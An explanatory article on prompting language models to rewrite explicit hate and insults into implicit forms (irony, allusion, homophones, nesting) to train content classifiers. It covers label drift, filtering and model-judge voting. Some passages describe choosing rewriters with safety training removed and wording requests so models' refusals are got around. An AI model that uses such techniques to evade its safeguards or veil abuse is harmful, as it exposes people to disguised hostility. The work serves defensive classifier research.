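# Rewriting prompts that generate implicit harmful samples for training content classifiers

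## Content classifiers and why they miss implicit harm

A content classifier is a model that decides whether a text breaks a content policy. Social media companies run classifiers on posts and comments. AI companies run them on a language model's inputs and outputs, where they are usually called guardrails. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and the harmful examples are mostly blunt, such as slurs, threats and open insults. They often miss hostility that a writer only implies. One remedy is to prompt a language model to rewrite the blunt examples so that the harm is implied or disguised, then train the classifier on both versions.

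To build a classifier, developers collect texts, have annotators label each one harmful or harmless, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold the operator chose. Because the labels don't include the annotators' reasons, any feature that separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones will lower the training error, even if it is unrelated to harm.

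The operator's policy defines what counts as "harmful". A gaming forum may allow swearing that a homework site bans, and research datasets also define harm differently. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) points out that general datasets label all harmful speech as positive, while datasets built for implicit hate label only implicit hate as positive and put open slurs in the negative class with harmless text. A classifier trained on general data and tested on implicit-hate data is therefore marked wrong each time it flags an open slur. Most public research concerns hate speech, meaning hostility toward people because of their race, religion, sex or a similar trait.

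### Explicit harm, implicit harm and obfuscation

The same insult can be explicit, implicit or obfuscated. "Your brother is an idiot" is explicit harm because the insult is stated outright. "Your brother has many gifts, and I'm sure thinking will turn out to be one of them" is implicit harm because each word is polite and the reader has to infer the insult. "Your brother is an 1d10t" is obfuscation, which changes the surface of the text to hide the insulting word but leaves the meaning readable. A program that restores normal spelling turns the obfuscated version back into the explicit one, but it doesn't change the implicit version, which is already spelled normally.

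Researchers define implicit harm differently. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) follows a common working rule and calls abuse implicit when it contains no slur or swear word, though it acknowledges that this is not the term's linguistic meaning. "People like your brother shouldn't be allowed to vote" is implicit under the second definition because it contains no slur or swear word, but it is hardly coded or indirect. The reported share of implicit harm in a dataset therefore depends considerably on the definition used.

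### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, and 100 of them break its rules, 90 explicitly and 10 implicitly. Its classifier flags 90 comments, of which 82 are harmful (81 explicit, 1 implicit) and 8 are harmless.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 82/90, or 0.91.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 82/100, or 0.82.
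- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.86.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) links low precision to the risk of over-censorship and low recall to the risk of letting hate spread. Many papers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes. In the example, the harmless class scores 0.99, which raises macro-F1 to 0.92 and overstates how well the classifier detects harm.

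This classifier caught one implicit comment out of ten. If it had caught none, its F1 would still round to 0.86. A classifier can therefore get a good overall score while missing nearly all implicit harm, as long as implicit harm is a small part of the test data, which it usually is.

### Why collected data is short of implicit harm

Harmful posts are a small minority, so researchers who want thousands of them seldom sample at random. They search for offensive words and label the results. ElSherief and colleagues found that 69.8% and 73.9% of the hateful posts in two large Twitter collections that began from lists of offensive terms contain profanity. In their own corpus, which they gathered in a way meant to exclude such posts, 3.2% do. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) likewise reports that the mix of sampling method and source platform determines whether a dataset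 holds mostly explicit or mostly implicit abuse.

Estimates of the shortage vary widely. Yin and Zubiaga found that only 22 of the 1,430 hateful posts (1.5%) in one of those two collections, the Davidson dataset, contain no slur or swear word. Almohaimeed and colleagues, using a different word list and a broader harmful class, put the figure for the same dataset at 14%, and the profanity count of ElSherief and colleagues implies about 30%. Yin and Zubiaga's figure is lower partly because they counted with Hatebase, an online lexicon of slurs, and the Davidson posts were collected by searching for terms in that same lexicon.

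Sampling at random avoids the bias but requires a lot of labelling. *HateDay* (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day and had annotators review all of them. Implicit harm can be scarce even in samples collected without keywords. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, half chosen at random and half spread evenly over the scores of an existing classifier. Annotators judged 31% of the tweets hateful and only 7% of those implicitly hateful, which leaves a little over 200 implicit examples. Sampling by classifier score may have lowered that number if the classifier gave implicit hate the same low scores as ordinary chat.

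Annotators also disagree most about these texts. Bokaei and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.69 on whether a tweet is hateful, 0.51 on whether the hate is implicit, and 0.43 for hate that works through a cultural or historical allusion, because not every annotator recognised the allusion. In *Latent Hatred*, all three crowd workers gave the same label to only 45.6% of the tweets. If the label is decided by majority vote and two of three annotators miss the point of a hateful remark, it enters the training data labelled as harmless, and the classifier learns to treat such remarks as harmless. Cheremetiev and colleagues reviewed their classifiers' high-confidence errors on *Latent Hatred* and found several posts labelled "not hate" that looked plainly hateful.

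### Words as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text harmful. Data gathered by keyword contains many shortcuts. Yin and Zubiaga's counts for Founta, a dataset of about 100,000 tweets, imply that a rule flagging every tweet with a listed slur or swear word would reach a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.82 on the offensive and hateful labels combined. The same rule would catch 54% of the hateful tweets. A model can therefore get most of its training score from vocabulary, and the examples that would train it to use other features are few and inconsistently labelled.

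A classifier that relies on rude words misses polite contempt and may flag a friendly "that's a great bloody idea". Classifiers can also learn to treat the name of a minority group as evidence of abuse, because abusive posts mention minorities so often. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites one widely used dataset in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic posts. An out-of-distribution test, which uses data gathered or written differently from the training data, reveals some of these errors. According to the studies that Yin and Zubiaga review, macro-F1 most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points when a classifier is tested on a dataset other than its own, though differences in topic and in the definition of abuse account for part of the fall.

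*ParsHate* shows the gap on naturally occurring posts most clearly. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on the Persian tweets. Both scored an F1 of about 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but on implicit hate they scored 4.4 and 6.2. Implicit tweets made up 7% of the hate in the data and about 31% of the hate that Llama 3 missed. A test split of one fifth holds only about 40 implicit tweets, so the decimals mean little, but the gap is large regardless. GPT-5, which was not trained on the dataset, missed implicit hate less often, but in doing so it flagged harmless figures of speech.

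That exchange of one error for another also appears in an English test by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ran five open systems on two sets of short test sentences from the HateCheck suite. One set states hatred without slurs, swearing or open insults. The other contains harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to object to it.

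| System | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7% | 60.7% |

The last three are recent guardrails. PolyGuard flags nearly all the hateful sentences (middle column), but it also flags most of the harmless ones. Its scores rank hateful sentences above harmless ones better than chance, so it has learned something beyond group names, but human annotators separated the same English sentences almost perfectly. However, the guardrails were designed to screen requests to a language model, not social media posts, and the lead authors work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety software.

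General language models also miss implicit harm when asked for a verdict. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on *Latent Hatred*, where it reached an F1 of 0.65 on the hateful class, the same as a small trained classifier. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), the tested prompting methods caught between 42% and 59% of implicit hate on average, and a system of several cooperating agents caught 75%.

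### From collecting implicit text to rewriting it

If classifiers miss implicit harm because they have seen so little of it, training them on more examples should help. ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups, used a classifier and two word lists to remove the openly hateful ones, and paid crowd workers to label the rest. This produced 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets and 933 explicitly hateful ones. Annotators later wrote out in plain words what each implicit tweet implied. Training on such data seems to help a great deal. The best classifiers of Cheremetiev and colleagues reach an F1 of 0.74 on the dataset's implicit hate, compared with scores below 0.10 in *ParsHate*. The comparison is loose, since the languages differ and hate is far more common relative to harmless text in the first test than implicit hate is in the second. The data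 is also limited, because a few thousand tweets from hate groups over three years cover only a narrow range of what people imply about one another.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used a language model to produce training examples in large numbers. For each of 13 minority groups, they collected a set of harmful sentences and a set of harmless ones, with 20 to 50 sentences in each set. They gave samples from these sets to GPT-3, an early large language model that continued the pattern in its prompt. It generated 274,186 new statements, about half harmful and half harmless, of which 98.2% contain no profanity or slur. They balanced harmful and harmless statements for each group so that a group's name would no longer predict the label. Further training on these statements improved existing classifiers by 7 to 19% on three datasets of human-written text. Generated text can introduce other shortcuts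 for classifiers to learn, but this was good evidence that training on synthetic examples helps at least partly with human-written text.

Later models follow instructions, so researchers could take a more direct approach and ask a model to rewrite an existing harmful text in an indirect form. Almohaimeed and colleagues used Llama 3 to paraphrase about 51,000 explicit samples as implicit ones. The 8-billion-parameter version often just repeated its instructions, but the 70-billion-parameter version could do the task, taking a little under ten seconds per sample. In this procedure, the original labelled text is the seed, the model is the rewriter, and its output is a rewritten sample, which normally keeps the seed's label.

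Rewriting starts from a seed text written by a person, which fixes the target, topic and attitude and gives a checker something to compare the output with. When text is generated from nothing, the prompt names a category of harm and the model supplies the rest. (*ToxiGen* lies somewhere between, since its prompts contain real sentences but no output corresponds to any one of them.) Rewriting may also make it easier to get past the model's own safety training. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) gives this as a reason for building its test set by transforming existing hateful posts into reasonable-sounding arguments, because models often refuse to produce such text from scratch. On average, twelve detection systems caught 76.8% of the original posts, 43.5% of the rewritten ones, and 21.2% of a version with the hostility veiled further.

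Rewriting doesn't extend coverage beyond the seed samples. If the seeds came from a keyword search, the rewritten samples will lack the keywords but still cover only the topics and targets that the search found. The label inherited from the seed may also be wrong. In a check of 500 samples per version, annotators accepted 85% of the basic rewrites in *SoftHateBench* as valid veiled hate, but only 64% of the most veiled, so some of the apparent misses at that level may be correct classifications. A rewriter that turns "Your brother is an idiot" into "Your brother has his own way of doing things" may have removed the insult altogether, but the sample still enters the training data labeled as harmful. This change in the true label during rewriting is called label drift.

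## How a rewriting prompt produces implicit samples

A rewriting prompt contains a seed text, its category of harm and a strategy such as irony. It also specifies what the new text must preserve and the output format. These instructions affect whether the rewritten text still conveys the original insult. The rewriter returns several candidates, and the developers keep the ones that pass their checks.

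In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rewriting prompts of this kind to build training data for a Chinese guardrail. They started with 46,742 prompts that real users had sent to language models deployed in China. They kept 3,697 of these as samples and used the rest only as seeds. Rewriting added 109,312 samples to the finished dataset, 77,351 for training and 31,961 for testing. More than half of the added samples (60,952) are harmless, because the team also used separate instructions to rewrite harmless seeds.

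The dataset contains 597 harmful prompts from the original collection in the users' own words and 48,360 harmful rewrites. Almost all the harmful examples the classifier learns from in this collection are therefore rewrites.

### What each part of the prompt controls

CHILLGuard's prompt starts with a fixed part that sets out the rewriter's role, the output format and the rules for preserving meaning. The variable part that follows contains the category, the strategy and three seed texts.

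The role establishes that the task is to rewrite a text. This matters because the seeds are questions and requests, which a language model would normally answer. In a similar prompt for a later stage, Yu and colleagues forbid the rewriter to answer the seed. Without that rule, some of the "user requests" in the dataset would be model replies.

The category determines which harm the new text has to contain. CHILLGuard sorts harm into 31 narrow categories, so a rewrite can remain harmful but fall into the wrong category. For example, rewriting "Your brother is an idiot" as "Your brother had better watch out" replaces an insult with a threat.

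*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) depends on the category much more, because its seeds are harmless. Its rewriter receives a harmless text, a target category and a closely related category to avoid. For example, if the text is "Your brother missed the bus", the target is insults and the category to avoid is threats, the rewriter could produce "Your brother missed the bus again, the idiot". The rewriter also writes a question about each category, and the guardrail learns to answer yes to "Does this text insult someone?" and no to "Does this text threaten someone?" The second answer would be wrong if the rewritten text also contained a threat.

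This procedure produced about 4.4 million training samples, and it can generate samples for any category a developer defines. The drawback is that the model invents all the harmful content in them, whereas a harmful CHILLGuard rewrite starts from something a user typed.

The strategy specifies how to make the harm indirect. Without one, the rewriter may leave the harm explicit. The prompt in CHILLGuard's later stage calls for subtle wording but includes no strategy, and one version of the rewriter tended to return near-paraphrases that kept the telltale keywords. Such samples add little because the classifier can already flag them. A differently trained version did better with the same prompt, so the missing strategy was not the only cause.

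The preservation rule requires the rewriter to keep the seed's meaning and, if the seed is harmful, its intent. The strategy makes this rule hard to follow, because the easiest way to make an insult less direct is to make it milder. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a harmful seed stays harmful. In one published example from CHILLGuard's later stage, a request for a passage that stereotypes a religious group became a request to analyse how the media stereotype such a group, which a journalism student might make in good faith. For the main dataset, Yu and colleagues had four other language models vote on whether each sample was harmful.

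The output format lets a program collect the results. CHILLGuard's prompt calls for exactly three rewrites, separated by semicolons, with no introduction or explanation. A rewrite that contains a semicolon would presumably be split into two broken samples. Models also often add unwanted material. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short statements about 34 identity groups. They then had to remove quotation marks, speakers' names, stage directions and, with one model in particular, the reasoning that came before the statement. If such material appears mostly in harmful samples, the classifier can learn it as a shortcut.

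Developers request several candidates because any one of them may fail. CHILLGuard's prompt takes three seeds and returns three rewrites, apparently one for each. The final dataset holds 2.3 rewrites for every prompt collected, so the average seed must have gone through the prompt more than twice. The later stage produces four candidates per seed at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. If it is very low, the four candidates are nearly identical, and if it is high, they stray further from the seed.

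### The four strategy families

For harmful seeds, Yu and colleagues name four main families of strategy: homophones, cultural allusion, irony and the nesting of one meaning inside another.

Homophone substitution replaces a revealing word with one that sounds the same. Chinese offers many opportunities for this because so many characters share a pronunciation. The replacement is often an ordinary word, so a spelling checker won't flag it. The classifier has to detect that the word doesn't make sense in context and identify the similar-sounding word that does. CHILLGuard groups homophones with look-alike characters, abbreviations, emoji and the private codes of online communities. Codes are the hardest of these because neither their sound nor their shape indicates their meaning, so a classifier must have encountered the code before or infer its meaning from context.

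In a cultural allusion, the writer makes the harmful point through a proverb, a historical event or a literary character. The classifier has to recognize the story, then identify which present-day person or group the writer means and which role they play in it. People find this hard too, as the annotators' disagreements in *ParsHate* showed.

An ironic insult expresses contempt in words of praise, so a classifier that relies on the tone of individual words will score it as friendly. To classify it correctly, the classifier has to detect that the praise doesn't match the facts. Those facts are sometimes in the text itself and sometimes in the post it answers. In the second case, a classifier that reads only the reply may be unable to tell irony from a compliment.

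Nesting places the harmful point inside a longer text that looks respectable as a whole, such as an academic discussion. Most of the words are harmless, and the classifier has to find the few that aren't. It also has to account for how the surrounding text treats them, since an article that repeats an insult to condemn it can share nearly all its vocabulary with one that endorses it.

Homophone substitution obfuscates the wording, so it seldom changes the true label. Allusion, irony and nesting change how the text conveys its meaning, such as who stands for whom in a comparison or whether praise is sincere, so a small mistake by the rewriter can make the text harmless.

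In CHILLGuard, Yu and colleagues count homophone substitution as implicit harm along with the other three strategies and report one combined total. It is therefore unclear how many of the 48,360 harmful rewrites train a classifier to infer meaning and how many train it to recognize disguised spellings.

### One insult, two strategies

Suppose the seed is "Your brother is an idiot", the category is insults, and the developer tries irony and cultural allusion. The table shows four invented candidates.

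| Strategy | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. Truly a great mind." | Usable: the praise clashes with the facts |
| Irony | "Your brother has a great mind." | The insult has gone |
| Cultural allusion | "Your brother would have helped the Trojans pull the horse in." | Usable, if the reader knows that Greek soldiers were hiding inside |
| Cultural allusion | "Your brother is as stupid as the Trojans with their horse." | The insult is still explicit |

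The plain compliment is the dangerous failure, because this kind of label drift teaches a classifier to flag compliments. The last candidate has the correct label but is of little use, because the word "stupid" makes the insult explicit. Developers need to check both the label and the wording, since a label check alone would accept the last candidate and a check for rude words alone would accept the compliment.

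The usable ironic version also adds a detail that wasn't in the seed, the locked car. The rewriter has to invent it because irony requires a fact that clashes with the praise, and the seed doesn't contain one. A preservation rule that banned all additions would exclude this version, so a workable rule has to protect the target and the attitude while allowing some freedom over details.

### Matching strategies to category and language

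CHILLGuard assigns its strategies by category. It uses the four families above for two of its five broad groups, political content and discrimination. Harm in those two groups is often an attitude towards an institution or a group of people, which writers can easily imply.

Commercial violations are more often requests for help in breaking a rule. Apart from surface disguises, the strategies for these requests mostly change how they present the people involved and their motives. For violations of personal rights, several strategies recast the harmful statement as gossip, opinion or a joke. The strategies for the remaining group, wrong or useless information, imitate the form of sound scientific writing without the substance. Irony would work poorly there, because a false claim misleads people only if they take it seriously.

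The choice of strategy also depends on the language. Homophones depend on the sounds of one language, and allusions depend on stories that its readers know. English readers know the Trojan horse, but they may not understand a Chinese proverb translated word for word. Yu and colleagues ran all their rewriting prompts in Chinese, so a team working in English would need its own list of strategies. The researchers did not compare matched strategies with a single list for every category, so the case for matching rests on this kind of reasoning.

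### Plain paraphrase and informal rewriting

Simpler prompts name no strategy for hiding the harm. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don’t Augment, Rewrite?*, compared two kinds on English abuse data. They wanted to replace real posts, which researchers often can't share, with rewrites that nobody could trace to an author. One kind instructed Llama 2, an open language model, to paraphrase a post and keep its meaning. The other also called for more informal language, to counter safety-trained models' drift towards neutral wording.

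They wrote three prompts of each kind and ran each one three times, which gave at least nine candidates per post for each kind. They discarded near-copies of the original post and any candidate that a classifier labelled differently from it, then picked one of the remaining candidates at random.

| Dataset | Original posts | Posts with a usable paraphrase | Posts with a usable informal rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
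| Tweets on three political topics | 2,161 | 1,444 (67%) | 1,557 (72%) |
| Posts from several platforms | 3,013 | 2,435 (81%) | 2,587 (86%) |

Informal prompts did slightly better on both datasets. Even so, after nine or more attempts, over a quarter of the tweets had no usable rewrite of either kind. Between 95 and 98% of the rejected candidates failed because the classifier gave them a different label. That figure reflects more than softening, because some of the posts are harmless and the classifier makes mistakes.

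The advantage did not carry over to the classifiers that Casula and colleagues trained on the rewritten posts. On the tweets, macro-F1 was 0.779 with paraphrases, 0.783 with informal rewrites and 0.779 with the original posts. Neither kind of prompt was clearly better across their tests.

Paraphrasing did change the vocabulary. In the original tweets, four of the five words most typical of abuse were swear words. After paraphrasing, only one was, and "person", "individual" and "expressing" had joined the list. But polite vocabulary doesn't make an insult implicit. "Your brother isn't very bright" is a fair paraphrase of the seed and "Your brother's a total muppet" is a fair informal one, but both state the insult outright. Prompts like these can make a classifier depend less on swear words, but they don't require the rewriter to leave the insult for the reader to infer.

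### Refusals and the choice of rewriter

Companies train most general-purpose language models to decline requests for abusive text. A prompt to rewrite a harmful seed is such a request, and the model can't verify that the output will be used only to train a classifier. It may refuse openly, or comply but return something much milder than the seed.

Zhang and colleagues observed both responses. They gave all eight of their models the same 155,380 prompts, half for positive statements about a group and half for negative ones. A panel of six AI systems then judged which answers were hateful. The table shows results for five of the models.

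| Model | Prompts answered | Answers judged hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 67.1% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.2% | 18.7% |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 answered about the same share of prompts, but Qwen's answers were nearly five times as likely to be hateful. This suggests that GPT-4o mini softened many of the statements it wrote. The real gap may be smaller, because the three commercial models in the table were also on the judging panel and may have under-reported hate in their own answers. A separate count in the same paper also puts GPT-4o mini's rate higher, at 7 to 21% depending on the kind of prompt. All five models are older, and the prompts called for new text instead of rewrites, so the exact rates won't apply to a current rewriter.

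Softened samples do more damage than open refusals because they look like successful rewrites, and only a label check will catch them. A program can detect most refusals by their wording, and each refusal wastes only one seed. Some refusals are less obvious, and a second filter removed a further 8.6% of outputs, which carried disclaimers or discussed hate speech in general terms.

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) tested in *ToxiGAN* whether text from safety-trained models is useful for training. They kept half of the labelled training data in four hate speech datasets and replaced the other half with generated samples. The average F1 on the hateful classes was 44.0 out of 100 with no generated samples. It fell to 42.7 with text from a small GPT-4.1 model and rose to 45.5 with text from Mistral, a less restricted model that was given a few real examples. These scores are for a BERT-based classifier,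 and the three options came in the same order with a second classifier.

Li and colleagues suggest that the safety-trained models wrote fluent text with too little hostility, and that even Mistral tended to be polite. This explanation is plausible, but the models also received different kinds of prompts, and the study did not separate the two causes.

Because of these problems, builders often choose rewriters with little refusal training. Yu and colleagues used two models from the Dolphin family, whose developers leave out most of the usual safety training. The 24-billion-parameter model turned retrieved social media posts into prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model was the rewriter in a later training loop with the classifier. Yu and colleagues don't separately identify the model that produced the 109,312 rewrites.

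Models with their refusals disabled can still rewrite poorly. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used such versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 to turn neutral sentences into openly toxic ones, as training data for systems that clean up abusive text. The output was repetitive. One Qwen 3 model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common swear word in the human-written data appeared about 6,000 times.

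The models also did worse when the source text was already negative. Systems trained on toxic versions of negative film reviews preserved meaning less well than systems trained on human data, and Pletenev and colleagues conclude that adding toxicity to negative text often distorts it. Implicit rewriting is the opposite task, but both problems are relevant to it. Harmful seeds are already negative, and a rewriter that used the same ironic phrase every time would give the classifier a new shortcut.

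Model size also matters. Almohaimeed and colleagues found that the smaller of their two Llama 3 models often just repeated its instructions. A developer therefore needs a model capable enough to handle irony and allusion, but with little enough safety training to keep the insult.

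## Checking that a rewritten sample is still harmful

Giving a rewritten sample the same label as its seed saves paying annotators to label it again, but the label is wrong if the rewritten sample is no longer harmful. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) treats all such labels as weak until the developers have cleaned the data.

A rewriter can cause label drift by softening an insult until it disappears or by creating harm, often because it takes sarcasm literally. For example, the seed "Oh sure, my brother's an idiot for reading the instructions" defends the brother and is labeled harmless. A rewriter that misses the sarcasm could return "My brother is foolish because he reads instructions", which is an insult. If the rewritten sample keeps the harmless label, a classifier trained on it learns to let insults through.

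### How often rewriting changes the label

The most direct evidence that paraphrasing can change whether a sample is hateful comes from *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024). The study used three open language models to paraphrase about 30,000 labelled posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. Two annotators then relabelled 3,000 of the paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, half based on hateful posts and half on harmless ones. Almost half of the 3,000 had changed class, mostly from hateful to not hateful.

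A larger share of hateful posts lost their label than "almost half" suggests, because hateful posts made up only half of the sample. If nearly 1,500 labels changed and most of those belonged to the 1,500 hateful posts, then at least about half of the hateful posts lost their label.

Some of these changes have causes other than softening. The annotators counted refusals, and answers that only described the post, as not hateful. Such failures made up 14% of the output from Llama 2, 11% from Mistral and 5% from Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral's developer. A paraphrase could also stop being hate speech because it no longer mentioned the group under attack. Other people had labelled the original posts, so some of the changes are ordinary disagreement. Even the two annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.70 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But disagreement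 should change labels in both directions, and most of the labels that changed went from hateful to not hateful.

A smaller number of harmless posts became hateful. Casula and colleagues found that many of these were sarcastic posts that the paraphrase had made sound serious, while others came from annotators' disagreements or mistakes.

The three rewriters date from 2023 and 2024, and their prompt asked only for a paraphrase, without telling them to preserve the hostility. A current model with a detailed prompt may do much better, but the closest newer measurement, the annotators' check in *SoftHateBench*, suggests that drift was still common in 2026 and grew as the harm became less direct.

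Two other recent studies show how poorly a prompt predicts the label of its output, although they don't measure drift from a seed because they had models write hateful text from scratch. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues found that only 13.9% of 791,283 outputs were hateful. Even if all the hateful outputs came from the half of the prompts that called for negative statements, and the models answered both halves equally often, only 28% of the outputs from that half were hateful.

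In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent 1,836 requests to each of nine models, many worded to get around safety training. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two newer OpenAI models, produced no hateful text. An AI judge counted 1,253 hateful samples from a Mistral model. Only 918 of the requests to that model were for negative statements, so at least 335 of the hateful samples came from requests for positive or neutral text.

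### Filtering with an existing classifier

The easiest check uses a classifier the developer already has, trained on the original posts. The developer discards any rewritten sample if the classifier's label differs from the one inherited from the original post. Casula and colleagues used this filter in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, and in the later study they prepared the data both with and without it, so readers can estimate what it removes.

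| Rewriter | Samples before | Labelled hateful | Samples after | Labelled hateful | Share of hateful samples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28,289 | 26% (about 7,360) | 20,187 | 2% (about 400) | about 95% |
| Mistral | 29,344 | 26% (about 7,630) | 22,483 | 4% (about 900) | about 88% |
| Mixtral | 29,351 | 26% (about 7,630) | 22,370 | 3% (about 670) | about 91% |

The Mixtral set shrank by only a quarter, but the losses fell almost entirely on one class. About 7,630 samples carried the hateful label before filtering and about 670 after it, so roughly nine in ten were lost. The number of harmless samples stayed at about 21,700. (The published percentages are rounded, so these counts are approximate.)

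The filter was right to discard many of the samples, because they were no longer harmful. But the published relabelling totals are consistent with anywhere from about half to nearly all of the hateful paraphrases no longer being hateful, so we can't tell from them whether discarding nine in ten was about right or far too many. Classifiers trained on the unfiltered paraphrases did better on outside test sets despite all the wrong labels, which suggests the filter was too strict.

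There is also a more basic problem. Developers rewrite samples because the classifier misses implicit harm, and then they use the same kind of classifier to decide which rewrites are harmful. It will accept the ones that resemble the blunt posts it learned from. Suppose a developer rewrites 100 harmful seeds, and 60 of the results are still harmful:

| | Classifier flags it (kept) | Classifier passes it (discarded) |
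|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | 20 | 40 |
| Harm has gone | 4 | 36 |

In this invented example, the filter raises the share of correct labels from 60% to 83% (20 of the 24 samples it keeps). But it also discards 40 of the 60 valid samples, keeping only the 20 it could already recognise. The classifier most needs to learn from the 40 that were discarded.

The classifier can't separate the 40 good samples from the 36 failures because it gives both the same label. Two of the earlier rewrites show this: "Your brother has a great mind" and "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. Truly a great mind." The first failed, and the second is a successful hard sample. A classifier that relies on rude words finds none in either and gives both a low score. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the harm survived, but a low score could mean that the harm is gone or that the classifier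 missed it.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier already detects enough of the implied meaning to score the veiled insults higher than the real compliments. Generating more candidates, such as nine per seed, leaves more seeds with a usable rewrite, but the classifier recognised each of those rewrites as harmful, so they are probably among the blunter attempts.

An example from the later stage of CHILLGuard shows how hard it can be to decide whether a rewrite is still harmful. The seed is a question about selling drugs to colleagues, and the rewrite is a remark about the skill it takes to attend discreetly to private matters on a busy day. Yu and colleagues present it as a rewrite that hides the surface cues and keeps the harmful intent. But a reader who hasn't seen the seed would have little reason to think of drugs, so a classifier that labels the rewrite harmless may well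 be right.

A program can measure how similar a rewrite is in meaning to its seed. This check can catch a rewrite that has changed the subject, but it can't be relied on to catch one that has become too polite to be harmful. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model rewrites hate speech as non-hateful text while preserving its content. If that is possible, a rewrite can stay close to its seed in content and still lose the harm.

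### Voting by several models

General-purpose language models recognise irony and allusion better than a small classifier trained on blunt posts, so developers also use them as judges. For CHILLGuard, Yu and colleagues had four models vote on whether each sample was harmful: Qwen3, GLM-4.7, InternVL3.5 and Yi-1.5, all from Chinese organisations and with 30 to 38 billion parameters. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, broke ties, which gives the same result as a majority vote of all five. DeepSeek alone then assigned each harmful sample to one of the 31 narrow categories.

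The vote set the final label, regardless of the label the sample had inherited. A rewrite that has lost its harm can therefore stay in the dataset, labeled harmless, which is better than discarding it. But if the voters miss the insult in a good ironic rewrite, that rewrite is also labeled harmless and trains the classifier to accept veiled insults. A classifier filter that made the same mistake would only have discarded the sample.

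Voting corrects mistakes only when the models make different ones. Suppose each of the five models misses a certain kind of allusion 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, the majority is wrong on 16% of such samples. If they all miss the same samples, the majority is wrong on 30%, which is no better than using one model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such panels are. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the correct answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

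effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges if r is 0 and to a single judge if r is 1. The measured r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, four judges would be equivalent to about 1.8, and adding more judges would never raise the number above 2.6.

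The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems.

Judging how two sentences relate differs from judging harm, and the correlation could be higher or lower for Chinese allusions. But other studies have also found that judges share errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture.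 Choosing the best available judges can therefore make a panel's errors less independent.

Voting can still produce useful labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers trained on labels that several models agreed on. These classifiers matched those trained on human labels and, on several measures, beat the individual models that had supplied the labels. A vote can remove mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that the models share.

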